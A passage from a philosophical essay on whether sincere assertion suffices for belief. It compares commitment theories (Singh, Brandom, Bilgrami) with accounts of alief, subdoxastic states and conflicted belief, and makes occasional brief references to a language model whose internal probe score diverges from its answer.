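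Singh objects that answerability is a result of commitment. The traveller owes us reasons because she has committed herself, so saying that she owes them doesn't explain what she did to commit herself. He makes the same point about what Sam Shpall calls rational commitment. Someone who believes p, and believes that if p then q, is rationally committed to q even if she has never thought of q. Jones is committed in this way to the belief that Bill is Sue's father-in-law. Singh thinks this commitment must arise from a more basic commitment to the claims Jones started with.

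He models the basic kind on the commitments people make to each other. When Jacky commits herself to Joan, Joan's interests give Jacky reasons to act that they didn't give her before. Ruth Chang describes making such a commitment as exercising a normative power, an ability to create reasons by an act of will. She compares it to stipulating what a word will mean, where a person makes something true by deciding that it is.

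Singh holds that we use a power of this sort whenever we believe something. On his account, to believe p is to represent p as true by holding that very representation to a standard, namely that it is correct if and only if p is true.

Someone who forms the belief that it is 65 degrees Fahrenheit outside represents the temperature as 65, and in doing so makes the representation answerable to the actual temperature. If it is really 60, she is wrong by a standard that she herself applied. She doesn't have to think about any of this or decide to become open to criticism. But since she can usually reach the truth only through evidence, her commitment to the truth also makes her answerable for how she handles evidence. Singh compares her to Jacky, who couldn't reasonably tell Joan that she had committed herself to Joan but never to what that would require.

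A believer can have this commitment and fail to live up to it. Roy's hopes led him to overrate his daughter's planned restaurant. On Singh's account, he failed to live up to his commitment to the truth, but his optimism was still a belief. It would not have been a belief if Roy had represented the restaurant as a future success for reasons that he himself thought had nothing to do with whether it would succeed. Singh thinks no one can do that while remaining committed to the truth of the claim.

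This helps Singh to answer the obvious objection that people can't believe things at will. Bernard Williams argued that if someone could acquire a belief just by willing it, she could do so whether or not it was true, and would know this, so she could hardly regard the result as a belief. Singh agrees that nobody can believe in this way. On his account, the believer voluntarily ties a representation to the truth, and the words "only if" in his standard rule out tying it to anything else, such as comfort or profit. He compares belief to a monogamous relationship for this reason. He also points out that sincere assertion is voluntary, even though no one can sincerely assert a claim she doesn't take to be true.

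Other philosophers, such as Ralph Wedgwood, also say that a belief is correct if and only if it is true, but treat this as a basic fact about belief. Singh's theory explains the fact by saying that believers bring it about. A drawback is that the theory attributes something like an act of will to people every time they believe something, even when they form the belief by glancing at a thermometer.

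### Belief, acceptance, assumption and imagination

Michael Bratman distinguishes believing something from accepting it, which means taking it for granted in a particular context. A defence lawyer may accept in court that his client is innocent even though he is unsure. Whether this acceptance is reasonable depends partly on his practical purposes, so it can change when he leaves the courtroom. Reasonable belief doesn't vary between contexts in this way.

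Singh wants to explain why this is so, and he thinks a vague idea of commitment would make that harder. Jonathan Cohen described acceptance itself as a commitment to a policy of using a claim as a premise. If being committed to p only meant thinking, feeling and acting as if p were true, then the lawyer would be committed to his client's innocence while he was in court, and his acceptance would count as a belief he held only during that time.

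To avoid this result, Singh distinguishes standards for what a person does with a representation from standards for having it. The lawyer and a colleague who believes the client is innocent may do the same things in court. But the colleague holds her representation to the standard of truth, so she has made a mistake if the client is guilty. The lawyer has not, because he took his client's innocence for granted in order to defend him, and his representation only has to serve that purpose.

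Assumption works in a similar way. A mathematician can prove that there is no largest prime number by assuming that there is one and deriving a contradiction. Her assumption is false, but it is not a mistake, because she made it only for the proof. Imagination may have no standard at all. A poor man who daydreams that he has a million dollars has not got anything wrong.

This explanation is the strongest part of Singh's case, and it also creates a difficulty for the assertion view. The lawyer and his colleague could give the same closing speech, word for word, but only the colleague would believe it. To learn which standard each of them applies, we would have to know more than their words, for instance whether they would feel that they had been mistaken if someone else confessed. The requirement that a speaker be sincere is meant to exclude cases like the lawyer's, but applying it also requires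 knowing more than what the speaker said.

### Moore's paradox

Robin's remark about the side gate is an example of Moore's paradox, which has two forms: "The gate is closed, but I don't believe that it is" and "The gate is closed, but I believe that it isn't." McGlynn points out that there is nothing odd about "The gate was closed, but I didn't believe it", or about someone else saying "The gate is closed, but Robin doesn't believe it." We can even suppose that the gate is closed and that we don't believe it. Such a sentence is absurd only when someone asserts it about her own present beliefs, though many philosophers think that silently believing it is just as absurd.

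One explanation is that people who believe something also believe that they believe it. When Robin asserts that the gate is closed, she expresses a belief that it is, and so she also believes that she has that belief. When she adds that she doesn't believe it, she contradicts this second belief. Singh objects that this explanation makes Robin inconsistent about her own mind, when she seems to be inconsistent about the gate.

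His own solution is that sincerely asserting p expresses the same commitment that a person makes in believing p. Saying "I believe that p" expresses that commitment too, although it looks like a description of the speaker's mind. So when Robin says that the gate is closed but that she doesn't believe it, she expresses both a commitment to its being closed and the lack of that commitment. When she says that it is closed but that she believes it isn't, she expresses two opposite commitments, just as she would by saying "It's closed and it isn't closed."

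Singh concludes that nobody can sincerely assert p without believing p. This resembles the sufficiency claim, but it may hold only because he uses "sincerely" for assertions that express a commitment to the truth. To apply his conclusion to a speaker who merely answers in earnest, one has to show that such a speaker always makes this commitment.

Coliva thinks that some sentences of this form make perfect sense. McGlynn quotes her story of Jane, who tells her friends that her husband Jim is completely trustworthy, but goes through his pockets before doing the laundry and looks at his messages while dusting his laptop. After a psychoanalyst friend tells her about Freud, Jane gradually comes to understand her behaviour. She concludes both that she believes Jim is unfaithful and that he is not. According to Coliva, Jane can think this without absurdity because the belief she ascribes to herself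 is a disposition she discovered by observing her own behaviour. If she were expressing a commitment to Jim's being unfaithful, the thought would be absurd. Coliva concludes that Moore's paradox exists only because some beliefs are commitments.

Chan, in *Belief, Assertion and Moore's Paradox*, finds a related conflict between the theory that a belief must show itself in dispositions to act and the theory that anyone who asserts something presents themselves as believing it. Both theories are popular, but Chan argues that they can't both be correct because they have contradictory implications about Moore's paradox. This gives some support to Coliva's suspicion that "belief" covers more than one thing.

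Singh could reply that Jane is speaking loosely and has discovered a suspicion or a habit that she mistakes for a belief. Whether this is right depends on whether a disposition that runs against a person's commitments can be a belief. Coliva's view conflicts with the exclusion claim on this point, so Moore's paradox can't show which is correct. A test in which a language model avoided Moorean sentences wouldn't settle this either.

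Coliva still has to explain why the sentence is absurd when it does express a commitment. She first suggests that the speaker would be irrationally committing herself to reasoning from contradictory premises. But she notices that an irrational person might do this and report it accurately. She therefore makes the stronger claim that no one can knowingly and willingly hold two incompatible commitments, because they would require incompatible actions. If Jane wants to stay dry and is committed to its raining, she must regard herself as bound to open her umbrella. If she then commits herself to its not raining, she stops regarding herself as bound to open it.

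McGlynn is puzzled by the link between Jane's belief about the weather and opening her umbrella. Whether she ought to open it depends on her wish to stay dry and on whether there is a better way to do that, and neither is part of what she believes about the weather. If the belief alone doesn't settle whether she ought to open it, it is less clear why the two commitments couldn't coexist. Coliva's claim also covers only commitments that a person knowingly holds, so it doesn't rule out one that she has put out of her mind.

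### Implicit bias and the limits of Singh's account

In a footnote, Singh considers how his theory would apply to delusions and implicit biases. Suppose an interviewer sincerely says that women are as good at engineering as men, but keeps giving women's applications lower marks. Something in him may represent women as worse engineers. Singh says whether this representation is a belief depends on how we understand implicit biases. If they are stubborn representations that run contrary to a person's commitments, they are not beliefs.

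This is the exclusion claim in conditional form. On Singh's theory, the interviewer's representation isn't a belief because he hasn't committed himself to it. Its conflict with what he says is at most a sign that he hasn't, because a person could make two commitments that conflict. Suppose the shop owner opened one letter from the bank last March, concluded that her business was failing and then did her best to forget about it. If she never withdrew that conclusion, she may still be committed to it when she tells her friend that the business is sound. On Singh's account, she would then have two contrary beliefs, even though she would avow only one.

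Singh considers the objection that people have so many beliefs that it seems implausible that they make a separate commitment for each. He replies that his account best fits explicit, avowed beliefs, which a person has at some point asserted, aloud or in her head, and endorsed. He says that how far the account extends beyond these is a difficult question. For example, most of us have never considered whether we are less than 143 inches tall, but we would all immediately say yes if asked. Singh suggests that we may be implicitly committed to such things because they follow so easily from our explicit commitments.

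That may account for our beliefs about our heights, and for Moran's example that cars are not edible. It is harder to see how it could account for his example of the cat, which believes that there is a bird in front of it but presumably has no explicit commitments from which anything could follow. The person who senses that her brother is her parents' favourite is also a problem, because she would deny that he is, and it doesn't follow from anything she avows.

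Singh's concession weakens the case for excluding contrary states. If his theory covers only avowed beliefs, it can't show that an unavowed state isn't a belief. Anyone who uses the theory to defend the exclusion claim must treat it as a theory of all belief, and must then either explain the cat's belief or deny that the cat has one.

Even on that reading, Singh thinks that every belief is an inner representation, and that it counts as a belief because the believer holds it to the standard of truth. If the model in the bridge example carries a representation of the claim as false, that representation could be a belief even though it is internal, provided the model had committed itself to it.

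The same requirement applies to the model's "yes". To believe that the bridge opened before 1900, the model would have to represent that as true as well as being committed to it. If the probe's score of 0.1 showed that the model represented the claim only as false, the model would be committed to the claim but have no matching representation to hold to the standard of truth, so it would not believe what it had said. A probe score may fall well short of showing that, but someone who relies on Singh's theory can't dismiss the score just because it comes from inside the model.

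## Belief as a public standing that speakers give one another

Someone who says "I believe that Kant lived in Königsberg" seems to be describing her own mind, but she is also telling people where Kant lived, and they can correct her if he lived somewhere else. Brandom (1994), in *Expressing and Attributing Beliefs*, starts from the second fact and argues that saying what one believes changes one's status, because it means taking a stand on how things are, for which other people can hold one responsible.

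### Taking a stand

Brandom was reviewing a book by Arthur Collins, who argued that beliefs are not inner states. John can say that Mary believes Kant lived in Königsberg without having any opinion about where Kant lived, since he is only describing Mary. If Mary were only describing herself when she says "I believe that Kant lived in Königsberg", she should also be able to say it without having an opinion about where Kant lived. She can't, so Collins concludes that she isn't reporting an inner state.

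Brandom thinks a theory of belief has to fit four facts that are hard to reconcile:

1. "I believe that p" can be true when p is false. An author admits this about her own beliefs when she writes in her preface that the book must contain some mistakes.
2. Someone who says that John believes p has not asserted p.
3. Someone who says "I believe that p" has asserted p.
4. "Believe" means the same thing whether people use it of themselves or of others, since "I believe that p" and "John believes that p" both imply that someone believes p.

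The first fact suggests that "I believe that p" describes the speaker, while the third suggests that it makes a claim about the world. The fourth rules out the easy solution that "believe" has two meanings.

David Finkelstein objects to how Collins treats the theory that believing something consists in having a sentence, written in some kind of brain code, in a place called the belief box. Collins seems to assume that, on this theory, Mary could use an instrument called a cerebroscope to read her own box and announce, "I believe that Kant lived in Königsberg, but I have no view about where he lived." Finkelstein replies that if the theory is correct, a sentence in the box also causes the usual signs of belief, such as a readiness to assert it. A working cerebroscope would therefore never find that sentence in the box of someone with no view about where Kant lived.

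Brandom answers by narrowing Collins's claim to what people do when they say what they believe. People can report their own beliefs without taking a stand if they don't realise that they are reporting beliefs of their own. Mary might find a scrap of paper in a library with "Kant lived in Königsberg" on it, and say that whoever wrote it believes that Kant lived there. If she has forgotten that she wrote it herself, she has ascribed a belief to herself without asserting anything about Kant. She could likewise read out the contents of her belief box without asserting them, if she didn't know that believing something consists in having a sentence there.

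An argument about what people do when they say "I believe" doesn't show that beliefs are never inner states. This matters for the exclusion claim because, if beliefs were never inner states, the pattern behind the probe's 0.1 could not be a belief.

### Keeping score

The review ends by calling for an account of how people undertake commitments and attribute them to others. Brandom gives one in *Making It Explicit*, also published in 1994. According to its third chapter, to treat an utterance as an assertion is to treat the speaker as having undertaken a "doxastic, or assertional" commitment, where "doxastic" means having to do with belief.

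A speaker who is committed to a claim is answerable for it and for what follows from it. Other people may ask her for reasons and point out that it doesn't fit with something else she has said. She is entitled to the claim if she has the right to make it, which may be because she can give good reasons, because she heard it from someone entitled to it, or because nobody has given her grounds for doubt. Two claims are incompatible if being committed to one rules out being entitled to the other. A person can be committed to both, but then she is entitled to neither.

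Brandom borrows from David Lewis the idea that a conversation has a score, like a baseball game. The score determines what a speaker can do next, and each thing she does changes it. But conversations have no official scorer, so each participant keeps track of everyone's commitments and entitlements, including her own.

For example, suppose Maya and Tom are visiting an island, and their friend Lena is listening to them. Maya says, "The last ferry leaves at nine." Tom says, "No, it leaves at six." Maya answers, "The timetable on the pier says nine." Tom says, "That's the summer timetable, and it ended last week." Maya says, "Then I take it back." Lena might keep score like this:

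| Move | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Maya says the last ferry leaves at nine | Committed to nine; entitled by default | No commitment yet |
| 2. Tom says it leaves at six | Committed to nine; entitlement in question | Committed to six; entitlement in question |
| 3. Maya cites the timetable | Committed to nine and to what the timetable says; entitled to both | Committed to six; not entitled unless he can answer her |
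| 4. Tom says the timetable is out of date | Still committed to both; entitled only to what the timetable says | Committed to six and to the timetable being out of date; entitled to both |
| 5. Maya takes back her first claim | Committed only to what the timetable says; entitled to it | No change |

Tom challenges Maya in the second move by making a claim of his own, which he may also have to defend. If he could demand reasons without claiming anything, he could keep demanding them forever. In the fourth move, he accepts what Maya says about the timetable but denies that it supports her conclusion. When she withdraws that conclusion, she loses any commitments that depended on her first claim, such as the commitment that there is a ferry after eight. She doesn't become committed to the ferry leaving at six, because she may now have no idea when it leaves.

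Maya's first remark also gives the others permission to rely on her. If Tom hadn't objected, Lena could have told someone else that the last ferry leaves at nine, and referred them to Maya if they asked how she knew.

The three friends may keep different scores. If Lena believes that the late boat is always the Aurora, she can say that Maya has committed herself to the Aurora leaving at nine, even though Maya has never heard of it. To say that Tom knows when the last ferry leaves, Lena has to treat him as committed and entitled to his claim, and also commit herself to it.

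### Why assertion seems to settle belief

Lena's table doesn't record what went on in Maya's mind. Maya may have been thinking about dinner when she said that the ferry leaves at nine, but she was still committed to that claim. *Making It Explicit* compares this to the old British practice of taking the Queen's shilling. A man who accepted the coin from a recruiting officer had enlisted, even if he was too drunk to understand what he was doing.

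Of the commitment theories, Brandom's comes closest to the idea that asserting something is enough for believing it. Singh and Bilgrami both require more of a believer than her words. The public status Brandom describes requires only that a speaker do something that counts as an assertion among people who keep track of one another's commitments. If belief is this status, then anyone who sincerely asserts p believes p. Whether a language model can have the status is a further question.

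In the book, however, Brandom prefers to talk about commitments rather than simply equate them with beliefs, because he thinks the word "belief" is ambiguous. In one sense, people believe only what they are prepared to acknowledge, while in another they also believe whatever follows from it. Jones, who hasn't worked out from his other beliefs that Bill is Sue's father-in-law, believes it only in the second sense.

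Brandom's theory also allows for commitments that a person would deny. He says that people express doxastic commitments implicitly in their actions as well as explicitly in their claims. The shop owner's friend could therefore treat her as committed both to the business being sound, because she said so, and to its failing, if he thinks that is why she avoids the letters.

The probe's output of 0.1 is different. The model in the bridge example has not said or done anything that expresses it, so it would have no place in the score that the user keeps. This lends some support to the exclusion claim, but only for someone who already accepts that a belief must have a place in that score. Someone who thinks beliefs are inner states will say that the user's score is incomplete.

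Philosophers also dispute whether these commitments are normative, meaning that they concern what people ought to do or may do. Brandom compares commitment to obligation and entitlement to permission. Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, argues that this comparison can't be right, and doubts that commitment is a normative notion. The two pairs clearly differ in at least one way. People are normally permitted to do what they are obliged to do, but after the fourth move Maya is committed to a claim that she isn't entitled to. Laurier proposes to explain how claims support one another through people's acknowledgements of commitments, rather than through the statuses themselves. If he is right, the speaker's own attitude matters more than the theory first implies, and cases of lying also suggest this.

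### The liar

Suppose a landlord tells a tenant that an engineer inspected the boiler last month, knowing that nobody has inspected it for years. The tenant can now rely on what he said, ask him for the certificate, and blame him if it turns out there was no inspection. The landlord is as committed to the claim as an honest landlord would be, but he doesn't believe it. If being publicly committed to a claim were the same as believing it, saying that the boiler had been inspected would have made him believe it, and lying would be impossible.

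Brandom could try to avoid this result by distinguishing the commitments a person acknowledges from those others attribute to her, and saying that people believe only what they acknowledge. This works for Jones, who is committed to something he has never thought of, but not for the landlord, who openly acknowledges his commitment. He states it, repeats it when the tenant asks, and might even show her a forged certificate.

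A better reply is that the landlord's actions express a different commitment. Perhaps he lives above the tenant and has put a carbon monoxide alarm in his own bedroom because nobody has checked the boiler. A neighbour who knows this can treat him as committed both to what he told the tenant and to there having been no inspection. This explains why the neighbour can accuse him of lying. But the shop owner may also have two incompatible commitments, one from her words and one from her conduct, and she isn't lying. She may be conflicted about her business, whereas the landlord isn't conflicted about the boiler.

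The shop owner and the landlord seem to differ in how they reason when they make their own decisions. The shop owner might order more stock because she thinks the business is sound, but the landlord would never go without an alarm on the grounds that an engineer had inspected the boiler. Brandom could say that people fully acknowledge a claim only if they are disposed to reason from it in this way. This answer seems right, but it makes belief depend on something other than public standing.

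Suppose the landlord has no alarm and never does anything that gives him away. Everyone treats him as committed to there having been an inspection, and nobody treats him as committed to the opposite. He still doesn't believe there was an inspection. Brandom can say that everyone has kept the wrong score, since he allows that people can make mistakes about one another's commitments. But they are mistaken because of how the landlord is disposed to reason, and he would have this disposition whatever status they gave him.

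Brandom can explain lying only by giving up the idea that public commitment is enough for belief. The landlord's lie is not a counterexample to the sufficiency claim, because that claim covers only speakers who answer in earnest. But an honest landlord who said the same thing would have the same public commitment, so that commitment can't be all that makes him a believer. Anyone who uses Brandom's theory to defend the sufficiency claim has to explain what answering in earnest adds.

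### Three meanings of "commitment"

Philosophers have now used "commitment" for something a believer does, a normative state she is in and a status that other people give her. These make different demands on her:

| What a commitment is | What it requires | Is the lying landlord committed to what he says? |
|---|---|---|
| An act of the believer (Singh) | She represents the claim as true and holds that representation to the standard of truth | No |
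| A normative state of the believer (Levi, Bilgrami) | For Levi, she fully believes the claim or others that imply it; for Bilgrami, she is ready to accept criticism and try to do better when she fails to live up to it | No |
| A status conferred by others (Brandom) | She says or does something that leads others to hold her responsible for the claim, or is committed to other claims that imply it | Yes |

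A person can also be committed in one sense but not the other when nobody is lying. A woman who concludes that her brother has stolen from her, but never shows it, may be committed in Singh's sense even though nobody is in a position to treat her as committed. Someone who says the wrong word in a foreign language may have to answer for a claim she never meant to make. She is committed to it in Brandom's sense until she corrects herself, but she hasn't represented it as true.

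An argument that moves from assertion to commitment and then to belief has to use "commitment" in the same sense throughout. Asserting something normally gives a speaker a public commitment to it, but the landlord has that kind of commitment without believing what he says. The kinds of commitment Singh and Bilgrami describe are more plausibly enough for belief, but a speaker can assert something without having either kind.

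## What conflicted people show about the commitment view

The unopened letters are weak evidence against the shop owner's avowal, because a dread of banks would explain them. Suppose more of her behavior also counts against it. She keeps putting off renewing her lease, and she has talked her daughter out of joining the business. But she still orders stock for the spring, plans a party for the shop's tenth anniversary and sincerely says that the business is sound.

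The interviewer who says women are as good at engineering as men but gives women's applications lower marks seems to be in a different position. He isn't avoiding anything, and he would be dismayed to see his marks set out in a table.

Albahari (2013), in *Alief or belief?*, asks whether we should match people's beliefs to what they sincerely endorse or to what they do and feel. There are four possible verdicts on the shop owner:

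| Verdict | Does she believe the business is sound? | Does she believe it is failing? |
|---|---|---|
| She believes only what she avows | Yes | No |
| She has two conflicting beliefs | Yes | Yes |
| She believes only what guides her | No | Yes |
| Neither description quite fits | Not fully | Not fully |

Anyone who accepts both halves of the assertion view, for people as well as models, has to say that the conflicted person believes only what she avows. The verdict that she has two conflicting beliefs is compatible with the sufficiency claim but not with the exclusion claim. The other two verdicts are incompatible with the sufficiency claim, because if either is right, she does not fully believe what she says even though she answers in earnest.

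### States that fall short of belief

A glass walkway extends 70 feet from the rim of the Grand Canyon, above a drop of thousands of feet. Visitors who step onto it must think it will hold them, but some cling to the sides. Gendler (2008), in *Alief and Belief*, argues that these visitors wholeheartedly believe the walkway is safe, and that they cling because of a different kind of state, which she calls an alief. An alief links an appearance, a feeling and an urge to act, in this case the sight of a cliff edge, fear and an impulse to retreat. Aliefs are automatic, work by association and do not respond to reasons.

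Gendler finds aliefs in less dramatic cases too. The psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues gave people a square piece of fudge to eat, then offered them more of the same fudge in the shape of dog faeces. People were reluctant to eat it, although they knew what it was. Gendler herself once left her wallet at home and had to borrow cash from a friend. While explaining this to him, she searched her bag for the wallet so she could put the money in it.

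Gendler argues that no more familiar explanation fits such behaviour. The visitors on the walkway aren't trying to fool anyone. They don't doubt that it will hold, since they don't come back thinking they were lucky. Forgetting doesn't explain the wallet case either, because Gendler had the absence of her wallet vividly in mind while she was looking for it.

This is the best case for saying that a contrary state can be less than a belief, and a commitment theorist can readily accept it. The frightened visitor is committed to the walkway being safe, and she may well think her fear is silly. But Gendler relies on more than the visitor's avowal to identify her belief. She adds that people in these cases would bet on what they say, draw conclusions from it and mostly act on it. Only a few of their reactions point the other way, while much more counts against the shop owner's avowal.

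Gendler also says these are not cases of self-deception. Her example of self-deception is a mother who believes her child has committed a terrible crime but represents the situation, to herself and others, as if she believed the opposite. On this description, the mother believes the thing she can't face. If the shop owner is like her, he believes the business is failing. So the theory of alief doesn't help someone who wants to apply the exclusion claim to self-deceived people.

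Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes another kind of state that falls short of belief, the subdoxastic state, which helps to cause beliefs without being one. In an experiment by Julesz, people looked at two copies of a random pattern of dots, one with each eye. When Julesz shifted a section of one copy sideways, they saw that section floating in front of the rest or behind it. Some state in them must have registered the difference between the two images, but they could report only that some of the dots looked nearer.

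Stich thinks such states lack two features of ordinary beliefs. The first is access. If someone believes something and has no reason to hide it, she will normally say so when asked, and will be aware of it when she turns her attention to it. The second is what Stich calls inferential integration. Almost any belief can combine with others to produce new beliefs on almost any subject, whereas the state that registers the shifted dots is largely cut off from the rest of what a person thinks.

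The interviewer may be in a state of this kind. Stich describes a study in which Hess showed men two photographs of a young woman that were identical except that he had enlarged her pupils in one. The men found her more attractive with enlarged pupils but couldn't say why. Similarly, something in the interviewer might register the name at the top of an application and make the work below it seem weaker. If that is all that happens, he doesn't believe that women are worse engineers. But if he also gave women the simpler projects, expected a firm with many women engineers to miss its deadlines and advised his niece to study law, the state would be combining with his other beliefs in the way that Stich thinks is typical of belief.

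The shop owner's contrary state already does this, since it affects what she does about her lease and her daughter's career. She doesn't have normal access to it, but Stich says we might be willing to call a state a belief if some mechanism were actively blocking the person's access to it, as psychoanalysts say happens with unconscious beliefs. Her wish not to know could be such a mechanism. By Stich's tests, then, her state looks more like a belief than like whatever registers the dots, though applying the tests to a language model would take a separate argument.

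### Two beliefs, one of them hidden

When one person deceives another, the deceiver typically believes one thing and gets the victim to believe the opposite. If self-deception works the same way, the same person has to hold both beliefs. It is hard to see how she could do that, or how she could intentionally make herself believe one thing while she believed the opposite. *The Puzzle of Self-Deception* calls these difficulties the paradoxes of belief and intention.

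The best reason to accept that the shop owner has two beliefs is that each explains behavior the other doesn't. She orders stock and plans a party because she believes the business is sound, but she discouraged her daughter and keeps putting off the lease because she also believes the business is failing.

Bilgrami defends this verdict with the example of a woman who believes that she believes her health is fine, though her friends can tell from her behaviour that she is very anxious about it. Bilgrami thinks she is right about what she believes, although the simplest explanation is that she is wrong. In his view, she also believes, without being aware of it, that she is sick or might be. She may have suppressed this second belief because it is frightening, or because she is too busy to be ill.

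It is usually uncharitable to interpret someone as believing a flat contradiction. Bilgrami replies that it is uncharitable only when nothing explains how she came to hold both beliefs. Here there is an explanation, because she doesn't know about one of them. Other people know about both of their conflicting beliefs but never think about them together.

Whether Bilgrami supports the exclusion claim depends on what he takes the hidden state to be. He calls it a belief, and he explains the woman's anxious behaviour by dispositions that conflict with her commitment. On his account, the hidden belief can't be a second commitment, because people always know their own commitments. To have a commitment, a person must be prepared to try to live up to it, and she can't try to live up to something she doesn't know she has. Calvin Normore objected that he himself seems to have commitments he once undertook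 but doesn't acknowledge. Bilgrami answered that he uses the word "commitment" more narrowly than most philosophers. A person's beliefs may commit her to many further things, but he doesn't call these her commitments until she acknowledges them.

So the hidden state is a disposition and also a belief, in one of Bilgrami's two senses of the word. He therefore rejects the exclusion claim for self-deceived people. He does conclude from his pincer argument that beliefs and desires are commitments and not dispositions, but this makes better sense if it is only about beliefs in the sense in which they are commitments. If it were about every belief, the woman's hidden state wouldn't be a belief, and he would have to take back what he says about her. Elsewhere in the same text, he also repeatedly allows that beliefs can be thought of in either way.

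The view that a conflicted person holds two beliefs is less convincing for the interviewer. It implies that he has a hidden opinion about women, but if his marks are the only evidence for that opinion, something like the mechanism in Hess's study would explain them just as well.

### Believing what guides one's conduct

In *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Marley-Payne thinks that belief is normally connected with both speech and action, but that when the two diverge, only one of these connections can be part of what belief is. Intellectualists choose the connection with speech, along with conscious judgement. They can argue that beliefs are intelligent states, and that only states involved in language and conscious thought are sophisticated enough to count as intelligent. Marley-Payne finds this argument appealing at first sight but rejects intellectualism.

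Someone who goes by actions instead will say that the shop owner believes her business is failing. The best argument for this appeals to why we care about other people's beliefs. Suppose a cousin is thinking of lending her money. He would learn more from how she has dealt with the lease than from anything she told him. If he concludes that she thinks the shop is failing, he can also predict that she won't sign for another five years and would sell if she got an offer.

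But her avowed view also guides her. She acts on it when she orders stock, and she reasons from it whenever she thinks explicitly about the shop. So we can't decide what she believes by asking which view guides her until we know how to weigh her stock orders against her handling of the lease, and it isn't clear how to do that. The interviewer's case raises the same problem. If he also wrote his firm's equal pay policy and recommends women he has worked with for promotion, his conduct as a whole may support his avowal.

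Anyone who accepts this verdict must also explain what the owner expresses when she says the business is sound. She isn't lying, and her answer affects what she does next, so if it doesn't express a belief, it must express something very much like one.

### Neither quite believing nor failing to believe

Eric Schwitzgebel thinks there may be no plain answer in cases like these. In *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, he argues that to believe something is to be disposed to behave in certain ways, have certain conscious experiences, and draw certain conclusions or form certain intentions. A person who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous will tend to say so, refuse to wear them, feel revolted when she sees them and think less of a friend's taste for buying a pair. On his view, the belief is nothing more than this pattern of dispositions, just as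 being an extravert is nothing more than tending to act, feel and think as extraverts do. Someone can be an extravert at work and shy at parties, and a person can likewise have only part of the pattern for a belief. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel (2008) considers someone who sincerely judges that the races are intellectually equal but whose spontaneous reactions suggest otherwise. He thinks it isn't quite right to say either that she believes they are equal or that she doesn't.

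The main advantage of this view is that it allows for gradual change. Suppose the interviewer reads the research on Monday and concludes that women are just as good at engineering, but his marks take months to reflect that conclusion. Schwitzgebel would say that he comes to believe it over those months, as the rest of his dispositions change to match. A commitment theorist would say that he has believed it since Monday and is slowly learning to live up to it. They could agree about everything he says, does and feels in the meantime and still disagree about whether reaching a conclusion is enough for belief. His case can't settle that, because each side can describe it in its own terms.

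### Two-level accounts

Daniel Dennett and Keith Frankish would both say that the avowed state and the state that guides behaviour are of different kinds. Dennett calls the first an opinion and the second a belief. Beliefs are the states we attribute to people and animals to make sense of what they do, and they can change without anyone deciding anything. Opinions require language, because an opinion is something like a bet that a certain sentence is true. Dennett thinks people are usually talking about opinions when they speak of making up or changing their minds. On this account, the shop owner may hold the opinion that her business is sound while believing that it is failing.

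Dennett can accept much of what commitment theorists say about avowed states. People take a stand in forming their opinions and can be asked to defend them. But he uses "belief" for the other state, which the exclusion claim says is not a belief.

Frankish uses "belief" for both levels. Lower-level beliefs are unconscious, come in degrees and form without any decision by the person. Upper-level beliefs are conscious, all-or-nothing and partly under her control. She forms one by adopting a policy of using a claim as a premise in her conscious reasoning. A lawyer who takes his client's innocence for granted in court has adopted a similar policy, but he wouldn't use that premise when he wanted to reason only from truths. Frankish counts such a policy as a belief only if the person would use the premise in that situation too.

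The upper level depends on the lower one. A policy affects what a person does only if something makes her keep to it. Frankish thinks she keeps to it because, at the lower level, she believes that she has adopted it and wants to follow it. If he is right, people's commitments influence their conduct through states that they may never have avowed. A commitment theorist who refuses to call any such state a belief will need another explanation of how commitments lead to action.

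The dispute is partly about which level deserves the word "belief", but that doesn't support the exclusion claim that the contrary state is only information. Neither Dennett nor Frankish thinks that the states guiding a person's behaviour are only information.

### Whether the contrary state is answerable to reasons

The strongest objection to calling the shop owner's contrary state less than a belief is that it does nearly everything beliefs do. It explains several different parts of her behavior, and it would probably respond to evidence. If her accountant told her that a large order had paid off the loan, she might sign the lease that week and open the letters, whereas someone who only dreaded banks would still leave the letters unopened.

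It also combines with her desires. She discouraged her daughter from joining the business because she wants her daughter to do well. If she had a business partner she wanted to see ruined, the same state might lead her to sell him her share. In a draft of her paper, Gendler (2007) wrote that a belief motivates people together with their desires, whereas an alief triggers behaviour directly. A visitor on the glass walkway feels the same pull backwards whether she wants to impress her friends or only to get the photograph.

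Kwong (2012), in *Resisting Aliefs*, argues that ordinary beliefs and desires fully explain many of Gendler's own cases. If so, there is less need for a category below belief. But the explanation needn't involve a belief that contradicts what the person says. Someone may refuse the fudge without believing that it is dirty, because they don't want to eat anything that looks revolting. The shop owner might leave the letters shut because she thinks reading them would upset her. The lease and the advice to her daughter are harder to explain unless she takes the business to be failing.

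A commitment theorist can reply that a state may respond to evidence without being answerable to reasons. A thermostat responds to the temperature, but nobody asks it to justify its reading. If the friend asks the owner why she thinks her business is failing, she will say that she doesn't think so. She can at most speculate about what causes her to act as if it were. If he shows her little evidence of trouble exists, she can agree at once, since she has been saying so all along. The contrary state may persist anyway, like Jane's belief that her husband is unfaithful in Coliva's example, whereas a commitment would not survive if she knowingly agreed that it was false.

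This difference between the two states is real, but it supports the exclusion claim only if we also assume that a state must be answerable to reasons in this way to be a belief. Coliva doesn't assume this, since she calls both states beliefs, and people who aren't already commitment theorists have little reason to assume it.

The contrary state also seems more answerable than the reply suggests. It can be mistaken. If the shop is thriving, the owner has kept her daughter out of a good business because she was wrong about how it was doing. People would also blame her for the hidden belief. A supplier who gave her credit because she assured him that the shop was sound might well tell her, "You must have known." Krista Lawlor similarly argues against Bilgrami that when a self-deceived person hurts someone out of spite, we blame her for the spite as well as for not knowing about the harm. Bilgrami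 grants that people react this way but thinks they are not justified, because nobody is accountable for what she does from a state she doesn't know about. On his view, the supplier may resent the owner for knowingly leaving the letters unopened, but not for acting on a belief that was hidden from her.

Whether the owner says "I had no idea" or "I've known for months" when she finally opens the letters might be further evidence. Stich distinguishes recalling a belief from forming a new one. A woman asked for her mother's maiden name recalls a belief she already had. If the men in Hess's study are asked about the woman's pupils, they may notice that one pair is larger, but Stich thinks they then form a new belief. "I've known for months" would suggest that the owner, like the woman asked for the maiden name, already had the belief. It wouldn't prove this, since people often think after the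 event that they knew all along, but it would fit what she did about the lease.

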